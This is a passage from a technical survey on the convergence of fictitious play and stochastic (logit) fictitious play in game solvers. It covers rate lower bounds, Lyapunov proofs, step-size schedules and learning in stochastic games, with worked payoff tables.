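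Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026) that no bound of the form t^(−c), with a fixed c > 0, holds for the gap in all zero-sum games, even without ties. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). The rate t^(−1/4) needs 20 actions per player, and t^(−1/8) needs 76. Both players start with a prescribed action, and every later best response is unique. The researchers developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer has checked the proof in the Lean language.

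The games grow recursively. Each step takes a game with rate t^(−1/k) and adds actions that make its players repeat parts of their earlier pattern. The step from rock-paper-scissors to t^(−1/3) works as follows:

1. Divide rock-paper-scissors play into phases of three runs each. Every phase raises the highest score by 1, and phase q lasts for a number of rounds proportional to q.
2. In stage q of the new game, the players go through phases q to 2q − 1. This takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the highest score by q.
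3. A new "endpoint" action then becomes the best response. Its payoffs keep its score just below the highest one until the last of these phases ends.
4. Playing the endpoint action once brings in a group of "reset" actions, which first lower the scores of all the old actions and then raise them again by different amounts. This restores the score differences that belong at the start of phase q + 1, but at a higher overall level.
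5. The players compare only differences between scores, so they now go through phases q + 1 to 2q + 1 as if the later phases had never happened.

The resets also take on the order of q² rounds. After Q stages, the highest score is therefore on the order of Q², and the number of rounds is on the order of Q³. The gap is then proportional to 1/Q, or t^(−1/3). Applying the same step to the new game gives t^(−1/4), and so on. The difficult part is finding one fixed payoff table that makes the resets work at every stage and keeps the new actions out of play until their turn.

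The exact worst-case rate is still unknown. For 20 actions per player, the construction gives t^(−1/4), but the bound from Robinson's proof is t^(−1/38). Karlin's rate could still hold for typical tables. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) describes the conjecture as open for random games.

### Averages that never settle

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages approach the set of equilibria. If that set has more than one member, they may keep moving within it forever. Moon gives this example:

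| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column player can hold the row player to 1/4 by always choosing column 3. The row player can guarantee 1/4 by choosing row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the row player's average frequency of row 1 is strictly inside this range, the column player's only best response is column 3. That column pays both rows equally, so the row player has no reason to change rows and repeats the same one until the average leaves the range. The column player then switches to another column, which makes the row player switch rows. Each crossing of the range takes about twice as many rounds as all the earlier rounds combined.

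Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this if the player's equilibrium strategies fill a region, not just a point or a line within a larger space, if all of them use every action, and if the player's average starts outside the region. The game's value is still correct, and the average is close to optimal whenever the solver stops. But two runs of different lengths can return quite different strategies, and a program that stops only when the strategies stop changing will run forever. Tables filled with random real numbers almost always have a single equilibrium, but ties are more likely when the entries are wins, draws and losses.

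### Millions of rounds in a 6 × 6 table

In potential games, fictitious play can take far longer. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, studied common-payoff tables in which the payoffs form a spiral. This is the 6 × 6 version:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
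| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the players start at the bottom left, they have to visit the cells worth 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. Each move improves the payoff by only 1, but the new action must first overcome the large total that the old action built up in earlier rounds. If the players keep their current action in a tie, they stay at the first six cells for 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds, and they do not reach the 11 until round 4,745,360, whereas checking all 36 cells would find it immediately.

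Just before that round, the two average strategies yield about 9.78 against each other, and neither player could gain more than about 0.10 by changing strategy. A solver with a tolerance slightly above 0.10 would already have accepted them as an approximate equilibrium.

Panageas and colleagues proved that the number of rounds fictitious play needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, however the players break ties. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games with many players who have two actions each. With n players, fictitious play can need a number of rounds exponential in 2ⁿ to come within 1/2ⁿ of an equilibrium. The paper also proves that a family of smoothed versions can need exponentially many rounds in two-player games.

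### Faster variants

Fictitious play wastes time by overshooting. In rock-paper-scissors, each player keeps choosing the same action long after the players' averages have passed the equilibrium. Three recent variants are designed to correct this.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2023) introduces a variant in which each player works out the opponent's next best response, adds it to the opponent's average, and best responds to the result. This takes two best-response calculations per round. Cloud and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks as 1/t in rock-paper-scissors, in a four-action version of it, and in a family of games where each action beats the one before. For other zero-sum games they proved only the same slow bound as for the original method. They also compared the two methods on 1,000 random 30 × 30 tables, with the same number of best-response calculations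 for each. The original often did better at the start, but after 130 calculations the variant was ahead on essentially every table.

Optimistic fictitious play counts the opponent's latest action twice. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, proved that it has a 1/t rate in 2 × 2 zero-sum games with a single equilibrium in which both players mix. It also appeared to reach this rate in their experiments on 15 × 15 games. They found that having the players move in turn did not give the same improvement in matching pennies.

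Markakis and Santorinaios change the size of the step instead. Ordinary fictitious play moves the averages towards the best responses by a preset fraction, 1/(t + 1). Their "almost greedy" version searches for the fraction that makes the gap smallest, subject to a small minimum that stops it from getting stuck. They proved a 1/t rate, but the constant depends on the table and they could not bound it. On a random 50 × 50 table, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach a gap of 0.0001, and the new version took just over 4 seconds.

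### Solving thousands of tables

A depth-3 search with two players and four actions each has to solve 273 tables. If the gap equals the rate exactly, with no constant factor, a target gap of 0.01 at every node requires the following:

| Gap after t rounds | Rounds per table | Rounds for the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 100 | 27,300 |
| t^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 2.73 million |
| t^(−1/3) | 1 million | 273 million |
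| t^(−1/4) | 100 million | 27.3 billion |

A search is unlikely to encounter the worst cases often. The known slow games without ties need carefully chosen payoffs, and the smallest that Abernethy and colleagues report with rate t^(−1/3) has seven actions per player. The slowdown is also modest at first. After about 63,500 rounds, the gap is 0.013 in Wang's game and 0.005 in rock-paper-scissors. For most searches, the ordinary t^(−1/2) rate is the bigger problem, because each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many rounds.

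In a two-player zero-sum table, the solver can also check its progress. The largest entry of Ay is an upper bound on the true value, and the smallest entry of xᵀA is a lower bound. Fictitious play already calculates both to find the best responses, so the program can stop early at easy nodes and spend more rounds on hard ones.

The solver can also keep the best limits found so far and the strategies that produced them. In the first example, the row player's average after round 12 guarantees exactly 1/3, and the column player's average after round 54 holds the row player to exactly 1/3. By round 54 the solver therefore has the exact value and an optimal strategy for each player, although the gap between the current averages is still 0.22.

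Outside two-player zero-sum games, the program can still calculate how much each player would gain by deviating from the average strategies. This calculation can detect Shapley's cycle, but more rounds will not fix it, so the program needs a different solver for that node. A small gain from deviating is also less informative than in a zero-sum table, because approximate equilibria of the same table can have very different values.

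## What does stochastic fictitious play compute, and when does it converge?

Stochastic fictitious play uses a smooth best response, whose action probabilities change gradually as the payoffs change. In ordinary fictitious play, a tiny change in the averages of past play can make a player switch from one action to another. The stochastic version is meant to compute a logit equilibrium, where every player plays a smooth best response to the others. The averages always converge to one in two-player zero-sum games, but in some other games they don't.

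### Random shocks to the payoffs

In ordinary fictitious play, the players' average strategies can converge to an equilibrium even when their actual play is nothing like one. For example, the two cooks each receive 1 if they step to opposite sides and 0 if they collide. If both start by stepping left, each has seen only left after one round, so both step right. Each has then seen left and right once, and if both break ties by choosing left, they step left again. Over time, each cook's average approaches stepping left half the time. Independently randomizing this way would be an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 0.5 each, but the cooks collide in every round and receive 0.

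Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, objected to this kind of convergence because the averages settle while the actions don't, and because players who choose independently can end up with correlated actions. They adapted John Harsanyi's 1973 idea. In every round, each player's payoffs receive random shocks that only that player sees. The player always has a favourite action, but the choice looks random to everyone else. For two-player games with two actions each and a single mixed equilibrium, they proved that learning processes close to fictitious play converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

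Suppose action a has expected payoff u_a, and the player picks the action with the highest payoff after the shocks. The choice probabilities depend on how the shocks are distributed. One convenient choice is the extreme value distribution, in which a shock is at most z with probability exp(−e^(−λz)), apart from a constant shift. To find the probability that a wins, fix its shock at z, multiply the probabilities that every other action falls short, and average over z. Writing s for e^(−λz), this gives

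P(a) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−s Σ_b e^(λ(u_b − u_a))) ds = e^(λu_a) / Σ_b e^(λu_b).

This rule is the softmax, or logit, response, and λ is its precision. The spread of the shocks is proportional to 1/λ. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the player picks the better one with probability 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.99995 at λ = 10. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

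### Softmax as a trade between payoff and entropy

Random shocks are awkward to analyse. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, showed how to remove them. Under mild smoothness conditions, a player who faces random shocks chooses exactly as if they picked a mixed strategy x to maximise

x·u − V(x),

where V is a fixed convex cost with no randomness in it.

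The proof starts from the fact that raising the payoff of action b lowers the probability of action a at the same rate as raising the payoff of a lowers the probability of b. The choice probabilities are therefore the partial derivatives of a single convex function W(u), the expected value of the player's highest payoff after the shocks are added. The cost is the Legendre transform of W, V(x) = max over u of [x·u − W(u)]. Some costs, however, don't correspond to any random shocks. With four or more actions, for example, no random shocks reproduce the choices that the cost −Σ log x_a leads to.

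For softmax, the cost is −H(x)/λ, where H(x) = −Σ x_a log x_a is the entropy of the strategy. Entropy is 0 for a pure strategy and log m for uniform play over m actions, using natural logarithms. The player therefore maximises

Σ x_a u_a + H(x)/λ,

with the probabilities adding up to 1. If μ is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, setting the slope for each action to zero gives

u_a − (1 + log x_a)/λ − μ = 0.

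Solving for x_a gives a constant times e^(λu_a), which is the softmax rule. The maximum is unique because entropy is strictly concave. Every action gets positive probability because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero.

Hofbauer and Sandholm single out softmax from the many possible smooth rules. Some of these rules give each action a weight that depends only on its own payoff and increases with it, then divide each weight by the total. Softmax is the only rule of this kind that random shocks or a convex cost can produce.

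### Logit equilibrium

In a logit equilibrium, every player's strategy is the softmax response to the others' strategies at the same λ. It is a kind of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to model people who make mistakes, but who less often make mistakes that lose more payoff. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one logit equilibrium at any λ.

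At λ = 0 everyone plays uniformly, so there is only one fixed point. When λ is small, each player's response changes little when the others change their strategies. Applying the responses to any two different sets of strategies therefore brings them closer together, so there can be only one fixed point, as with Shapley's operator.

In two-player zero-sum games the logit equilibrium is unique at every λ, as Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, proved. One way to understand this is to give each player a bonus for entropy at the other's expense. The row player's payoff becomes

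xᵀAy + H(x)/λ − H(y)/λ,

and the Nash equilibrium of this modified game is the logit equilibrium of the original. The expression is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, so neither player can have two different equilibrium strategies.

Other games can have several logit equilibria when the precision λ is high. In the cooks' game, if λ is 2 or less, the only equilibrium is for each cook to choose a side with equal probability, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5. Above 2 there are two more equilibria, in which the cooks favour opposite sides. In both of these, at λ = 4, each cook chooses their favoured side with probability 0.979, and the expected payoff is 0.958.

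Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that if a sequence of these equilibria approaches a limit as the shocks shrink to zero, that limit is a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) describes one way to choose among several Nash equilibria, which is to start from uniform play at λ = 0 and follow the equilibrium as λ increases. There is generally only one such path, but it can bend back towards lower λ before reaching a Nash equilibrium.

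### The distance from a Nash equilibrium

Suppose x is a player's softmax response to the payoffs u, and u* is the payoff of the best action. Playing only the best action earns u* and has zero entropy. Since x maximises payoff plus entropy over λ,

x·u + H(x)/λ ≥ u*.

The entropy of a strategy over m actions is at most log m, so the player can gain at most log(m)/λ by switching to a best response. For four actions and λ = 10, this bound is log(4)/10 = 0.139, or about 7% of the payoff range if a loss counts −1 and a win +1. The Nash gap is at most twice this bound, or 0.277. To guarantee a Nash gap of at most 0.01 with four actions, λ has to be about 277.

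The loss never reaches this bound. Entropy equals log m only when play is uniform, and a softmax response is uniform only when all actions have the same payoff, so the player loses nothing. With four actions and λ = 10, the largest possible loss is 0.060, which occurs when three actions have equal payoffs and the fourth's is about 0.16 higher.

For the 2 × 2 table with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1), the solutions are:

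| Precision λ | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 1 | Value to the row player | Nash gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | None |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.379 | 0.306 | 0.326 | 0.146 | 0.462 |
| 10 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.046 | 0.139 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

The value starts too high, falls below 1/3 and then rises back towards it. It is also much more accurate than the strategies, because the two players' mistakes partly cancel.

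In any zero-sum table, the logit value is within log(m)/λ of the Nash value, where m is the larger of the two players' action counts. By the earlier bound on solver errors, d levels of undiscounted search add at most d·log(m)/λ to the error from the leaves. With m = 4, λ = 10 and d = 3, this bound is 0.416, or 0.376 with a discount factor of 0.9.

Actual errors can be much smaller. In the earlier two-level example, the table above describes the lower node, and the root's payoff matrix has rows (v, 0) and (0, 1), where v is the lower node's value.

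| Precision λ | Value at the lower node | Value at the root | Probability of row 1 at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.305 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.648 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

At λ = 10 the root value is off by only 0.007, but the strategy is less accurate. If the row player follows this strategy at the root and then plays the lower node perfectly, they can guarantee only 0.216 instead of 0.25.

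### The example at precision 1

Let p be the probability of row 1 and q the probability of column 1. Row 1 pays the row player 4q − 1 and row 2 pays 1 − 2q, a difference of 6q − 2. For the column player, column 1 is better than column 2 by 2 − 6p. At λ = 1, the logit equilibrium therefore solves

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 6q)) and q = 1 / (1 + e^(6p − 2)).

The solution is p = 0.466 and q = 0.311. At this solution, 6q − 2 is −0.136, which gives p = 0.466, and 2 − 6p is −0.797, which gives q = 0.311.

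The simplest way to look for this solution is to compute the right-hand sides from the current p and q, replace p and q with the results, and repeat. The next table compares this undamped iteration with a version that moves only 1/2 of the way to the new strategies, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. Each cell gives p followed by q.

| Round | Undamped iteration | Averaged iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 |
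| 2 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.616, 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.405, 0.084 | 0.602, 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.183, 0.395 | 0.567, 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.591, 0.711 | 0.536, 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.929, 0.053 | 0.461, 0.265 |

The undamped strategies spiral outwards and end up repeating four pairs of probabilities: (0.93, 0.76), (0.93, 0.03), (0.14, 0.03) and (0.14, 0.76). The averaged strategies spiral inwards, and after 100 rounds both probabilities are within 0.01 of the equilibrium.

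Undamped iteration fails here because it enlarges small errors near the equilibrium. If p is slightly too high, the next q is too low by 1.29 times as much, and the next p is too low by 1.49 times the error in q. In two rounds, the error in p has changed sign and grown by a factor of 1.92. Averaging prevents this because each player moves only part of the way before the other responds. Undamped iteration would also work with a precision below 2/3, where the responses are too flat to enlarge an error.

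Compte applies the same test to larger games by calculating the eigenvalues of the matrix of these responses. If every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, undamped iteration converges from nearby starting points. Undamped iteration generally fails at high precision in games with no pure equilibrium, and it can fail even when one exists. Compte gives an example with four actions. Three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and the fourth is a pure equilibrium if both players choose it. In one version of this game, undamped iteration is unstable at precisions from 2.62 to 7.24 but stable on either side of that range.

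### The Hofbauer–Sandholm theorem

In the process that Hofbauer and Sandholm studied, each player draws an action from their smooth best response to the other players' average play. The averages then include the new actions. If z is the current set of averages and B(z) is the set of smooth best responses to it, the expected change after round t is

(B(z) − z) / (t + 1).

The actual change is random, but the steps get smaller and smaller. A noticeable movement late in the process takes thousands of rounds, and over that many rounds the randomness largely cancels. The averages therefore follow the differential equation

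dx/ds = B(x) − x,

where s is roughly log t. One unit of s takes the process from round t to about round 2.7t, so it covers 17 rounds starting from round 10, but about 1,700 starting from round 1,000.

The rest points of this equation are the equilibria of the game with shocks, which are logit equilibria if the responses are softmax. Knowing the rest points isn't enough to prove convergence. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and has a single rest point. The differential equation's solution would stop there, but a small random step can carry the process past that point and start another lap. They therefore had to rule out motion that small random steps could keep going.

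They did this for four kinds of game, including the zero-sum and potential games from the previous section. The third kind is supermodular games, where actions have an order, such as low to high prices, and a higher action becomes more attractive when the other players choose higher ones. The fourth is games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. Such a strategy uses every action and does better than any slightly different strategy that a small group of players switches to.

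| Type of game | What the theorem proves |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | The averages converge to the only equilibrium of the game with shocks |
| Two-player symmetric, with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy | The same, if both players learn from one shared record of play |
| Potential, any number of players | With smooth enough shocks, the averages approach a connected set of equilibria; if every equilibrium also passes a standard regularity test, they converge to a stable one |
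| Supermodular, any number of players | The averages converge if there is only one equilibrium; with several, the proof leaves open some other unstable outcomes |

All these results hold with probability 1 from any starting point. They apply to the players' current strategies as well as their average strategies, because smooth responses converge whenever the averages do.

### Why zero-sum games converge

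The zero-sum proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps moving in one direction until the process reaches a resting point. Let X be the row player's smooth best response to y, and Y the column player's smooth best response to x. Define

L = XᵀAy − xᵀAY + [H(X) − H(x) + H(Y) − H(y)]/λ.

This is the total the two players could gain by switching to their smooth best responses in the game with entropy bonuses. It is 0 at the logit equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Hofbauer and Sandholm use the negative of this function.

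Under the differential equation, x moves towards X and y moves towards Y. This changes L in three ways:

1. X and Y change as well, but each already maximises its player's payoff plus entropy. A small change in either therefore makes no difference to L.
2. The payoff terms change at the rate XᵀA(Y − y) − (X − x)ᵀAY. The two XᵀAY terms cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves −XᵀAy + xᵀAY.
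3. Entropy is concave, so H(x) rises at a rate of at least H(X) − H(x), and H(y) at a rate of at least H(Y) − H(y). Both enter L with a minus sign.

Adding these up gives dL/ds ≤ −L, so L shrinks by at least a factor of e for every unit of s, or roughly in proportion to 1/t. This proof does not work for general-sum games because the cancellation in step 2 fails.

Faizal and colleagues used a similar function to bound the number of rounds for players who observe each other's full mixed strategies. In each round the players move a fixed fraction α of the way to their smooth best responses. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and m is the larger number of actions, the Nash gap after K rounds is at most

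(1 − α)^K V₁ + 2m²λα + 2 log(m)/λ,

where V₁ depends on the starting strategies. The first term is what remains of the start, the second is the error from taking steps that are too large, and the third is the distance between a logit equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. Raising λ reduces the third term but makes smaller steps necessary.

The method needs at most a constant times m³/ε² rounds to reach a target gap ε, if λ and the steps are chosen for that gap and the steps shrink over time. This bound holds for every zero-sum table, including the specially built ones on which ordinary fictitious play is much slower. If the players see only their own payoffs, the bound rises to about (1/ε)⁸.

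### Sampled actions or whole strategies

The solver in Albatross works differently from the process in the Hofbauer–Sandholm theorem. Instead of drawing actions and averaging them, it averages whole strategies, as in the λ = 1 example:

x ← x + α_t (B(x) − x).

Averaging the players' whole strategies, instead of the actions they draw, removes the sampling randomness and makes the answer more accurate. When a player draws actions with probabilities near one half, the average of 100 draws is typically off by about 0.05, and reducing that error to 0.005 takes 10,000 draws. In zero-sum games, the Lyapunov argument also applies when whole strategies are averaged.

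Randomness can be useful in other games, however. Suppose the cooks start with uniform strategies at λ = 4. Uniform play is a logit equilibrium, so a solver that averages whole strategies never leaves it and passes a value of 0.5 up the tree. If the cooks draw actions instead, their averages soon become uneven. The equilibrium at uniform play is unstable, so by the theorem for potential games they end up at one of the two coordinated equilibria, worth 0.958. Mahlau and colleagues describe a uniform start in their appendix but a random one in their main text. In a symmetric table like this one, the choice of start can determine the value that the search passes up the tree.

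### Choosing the step sizes

The appendix compares four schedules for α_t:

- 1/t, which gives every round equal weight in the average.
- t^(−2/3), which shrinks more slowly.
- A schedule by Nagurney and Zhang, which uses 1 once, 1/2 twice, 1/3 three times and so on.
- A self-regulating schedule, which is meant to shrink the steps faster when the error is growing and more slowly when it is falling.

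Mahlau and colleagues tested the schedules on 100,000 random two-player tables with six actions per player, at precisions drawn from 0 to 10. They tested zero-sum, fully cooperative and unrestricted tables separately. For each, they measured how far the players' strategies were from the smooth best responses to them. In zero-sum tables, where the logit equilibrium is unique, they also compared the value with the result of 10 million rounds of the 1/t schedule. The Nagurney–Zhang schedule did best in every test.

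The differential equation suggests why, since the sum of the steps so far measures how far the solver has moved along the equation's path. Each block of equal steps in the Nagurney–Zhang schedule adds 1 to this sum, so it reaches 10 after 55 rounds. With steps of 1/t, the sum takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10.

In the λ = 1 example, a solver that starts near the equilibrium converges with any fixed step below about 0.69. A step of one third cuts the error by almost a fifth every round, so the error soon falls much faster than 1/t. At λ = 10, the players respond much more sharply, so the step has to be below about 0.011. A step size that suits one precision may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

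### Where smaller steps do not help

Mahlau and colleagues also state that stochastic fictitious play always converges if the steps shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. They attribute this to a 1951 theorem by Robbins and Monro, but that theorem also requires conditions on the function whose root is being approximated. Shrinking steps only ensure that the solver follows the differential equation, so if the equation's solution cycles, the solver does too.

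Shapley's 3 × 3 game, in which ordinary fictitious play cycles, is an example. Its only logit equilibrium is uniform play, whatever the precision. Near that point, small errors grow or shrink under the differential equation at rates given by

−1 ± (λ/3)e^(±iπ/3).

The largest real part is λ/6 − 1. The errors die out when the precision is below 6 and grow when it is above 6, and no schedule of shrinking steps prevents that growth. A solver that starts exactly at uniform play stays there, but it moves away from the equilibrium from almost any other start. Hofbauer and Sandholm warn of this problem in Shapley's game. They also cite Benaïm and Hirsch's proof that stochastic fictitious play fails to reach equilibrium in a three-player version of matching pennies.

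The appendix is also wrong that undamped iteration is enough in two-player zero-sum games. The λ = 1 example is zero-sum, and undamped iteration ends in a cycle there. This matters less in practice, since the solver uses shrinking steps.

### Which mixed equilibria players can reach

So and Ma (2025) looked for a general test of whether smooth responses can lead to a given mixed equilibrium in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*. They start with a matrix J that describes how each player's incentives change when the others change their strategies. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of J are purely imaginary and remain so however the players rescale their own responses. Small errors then tend to circle the equilibrium without growing or shrinking, and the smoothing can reduce them.

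For two players with two actions each, let a be the change in the row player's preference for row 1 when the column player moves from column 2 to column 1. Let b be the change in the column player's preference for column 1 when the row player moves from row 2 to row 1. The eigenvalues are ±√(ab), so they are imaginary if a and b have opposite signs. In the zero-sum example, a is 6 and b is −6, so the mixed equilibrium passes the test. For the cooks, a and b are both −2, so the eigenvalues are real and the equilibrium in which they choose sides at random fails. The mixed equilibrium in Shapley's game also fails.

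So and Ma proved that if an interior mixed equilibrium fails the test, some form of smoothing makes the process unstable at high precision, however small its fixed step is. They also proved that if the game has a single equilibrium and the test holds throughout a region around it, the process converges from nearby starting points under every form of smoothing, as long as the steps are small enough. The step size that guarantees this shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ². Raising the precision while lowering the step size brings the strategies to the Nash equilibrium itself, with an error of order T^(−1/2) after T rounds.

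They also found that if the test holds throughout a region around a mixed equilibrium, no small joint change of strategy would benefit every player, leaving out the parts of each player's payoff that their own choice cannot affect. The cooks' random equilibrium lacks this property, because both would gain if one chose left slightly more often and the other chose right slightly more often.

### A guarantee against any opponent

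A smooth best response also protects a player even when the others are not learning. In *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, Fudenberg and Levine (1995) considered a player who uses the exponential rule against the historical frequencies of the opponents' actions. Whatever the opponents do, the player earns nearly as much as the best fixed action would have against those frequencies. The shortfall per round is the player's average regret.

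An argument like the one for equilibria bounds the average regret. Let ū be the average payoff that each action would have earned over the first t rounds, and let W(ū) be the maximum over x of x·ū + H(x)/λ. In each round, t·W(ū) rises by at most the sum of the player's expected payoff, log(m)/λ, and a term that shrinks like 1/t. The best fixed action's average payoff is at most W(ū). So after many rounds the average regret is at most about log(m)/λ, or 0.139 for four actions at λ = 10.

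Ordinary fictitious play has no such guarantee. As *Conditional Universal Consistency* explains, an opponent who can predict a player's deterministic rule can always choose the reply that is worst for that player. In matching pennies, a matcher who uses fictitious play could lose every round, even though one of the two fixed choices, always heads or always tails, would have averaged at least 0. With a fixed λ, the smooth rule's regret stays small but need not vanish. *Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play* studies a version in which the smoothing fades over time. For example, if λ grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the regret bound goes to zero.

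In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash gap of the average strategies is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, so low regret gives an approximate equilibrium. In other games, the players can have low regret while their strategies keep cycling. In Shapley's game, ordinary fictitious play cycles through the six cells where one player receives 1 and the other 0, so the payoffs sum to 1 in every round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. An equilibrium backup computed from the average strategies misses this higher total because it treats the players' choices as independent, which gives some weight to the cells where both receive 0.

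## Does fictitious play converge when the values of later states are still being learned?

The convergence theorems for fictitious play and its stochastic form assume a fixed payoff table. A search of a finite tree meets this condition because it finishes each table before starting the one above. But in a game that can return to an earlier state, the payoffs depend on estimates that keep changing. Researchers have proved convergence in this setting for two-player zero-sum games and common-payoff games, mostly with methods that update strategies faster than value estimates. In games with three or more players whose interests differ, programs have come close to equilibrium without such a proof.

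### A table that moves

Consider a zero-sum game with one state and a discount factor of 0.75. If both players choose their first action, the row player receives 1.5 and they play again. If both choose their second, the row player receives 1 and the game ends. Any other pair ends the game with nothing. If v is the current estimate of the game's value, the stage game is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
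|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.5 + 0.75v | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

With v = 0, the row player's equilibrium probability of row 1 is 0.4 and the table's value is 0.6. Setting v = 0.6 changes them to 0.339 and 0.661. Repeating this, which is Shapley's method, leads to the correct probability of 1/3 and value of 2/3.

Shapley's method solves the table completely before each change to v. If fictitious play instead continues through the changes, its averages include rounds from out-of-date tables. Suppose the row player has chosen row 1 in 400 of the first 1,000 rounds when v changes from 0 to 0.6. The player must then choose row 2 for about 180 consecutive rounds to bring row 1's share of all rounds down to 0.339.

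### Fast strategies and slow values

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, update strategies and values together but at different speeds. Let u(s) be the estimated value of state s, and let x be the players' current strategies. The expected payoff in the stage game is

f_s(x) = (1 − γ)r(s, x) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, x)u(s′).

The factor 1 − γ keeps values on the same scale as the payoff from one round. If BR_i(s) is player i's best response in this stage game, the two update rules are

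dx_i(s)/dt = BR_i(s) − x_i(s) and du(s)/dt = (f_s(x) − u(s))/t.

Strategies keep moving towards best responses at the same rate, while values move more and more slowly. The proof has three steps:

1. Payoffs are bounded, so the values change at a rate of at most a constant divided by t. The stage games eventually almost stand still.
2. In a fixed zero-sum table, the first rule makes the Nash gap shrink as e^(−t). A slowly changing table adds only a small error, so the gap still goes to zero.
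3. The expected payoff f_s(x) therefore approaches the value of the stage game. The second rule then moves u towards the result of applying Shapley's operator, and the operator's contraction brings u to the correct values.

The strategies converge to the set of optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. In an earlier version by Perkins, players valued the future by assuming that everyone would keep their current strategies. Perkins could prove convergence only for players who discounted the future heavily.

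Leslie and colleagues also state that the error in the values shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, but a simple example contradicts this. Suppose there is one state, and only the row player has a choice, between 0 and 1 in every round. The row player already chooses 1, but u starts at 0 when t = 1. The second rule becomes du/dt = (1 − γ)(1 − u)/t, so the error is t^(−(1−γ)). With γ = 0.9, the error is still 0.5 at t = 1,000. In ordinary fictitious play, t is roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds, so reaching that error would take about e^1000 rounds.

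### Players with separate estimates

Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, let each player learn separately during actual play. Player 1 keeps an estimate y(s) of player 2's strategy at each state and a table Q₁(s, a) of their own payoffs. At each visit to s, player 1 best responds to y(s) in the table, observes player 2's action a₂, and updates

y(s) ← y(s) + α_c(a₂ − y(s))

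Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + β_c[r₁(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)v₁(s′) − Q₁(s, a)].

The second update applies to every joint action a. Here c counts visits to s, a₂ denotes the strategy of always playing that action, and v₁(s′) is the most player 1 could expect at s′ against y(s′). Player 2 updates in the same way.

The strategies and tables converge to an equilibrium with probability 1 if play visits every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet certain conditions. The strategy step α_c and the value step β_c must both shrink to zero while their sums grow without limit, and β_c/α_c must go to zero. For example, α_c = (c + 1)^(−0.6) and β_c = 1/(c + 1) satisfy these conditions. The strategy step is then about 16 times the value step after 1,000 visits, and about 251 times after a million.

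The proof is difficult because the players' tables may not sum to zero, even though the game is zero-sum. Suppose a later state is matching pennies, and each player believes the other shows heads 60% of the time. The matcher expects to gain 0.2 by showing heads, and the opponent expects to gain 0.2 by showing tails. These values sum to 0.4, and they enter the tables for earlier states. Sayin and colleagues construct a Lyapunov function that also works for such tables, and use it to show that their sums approach zero over time.

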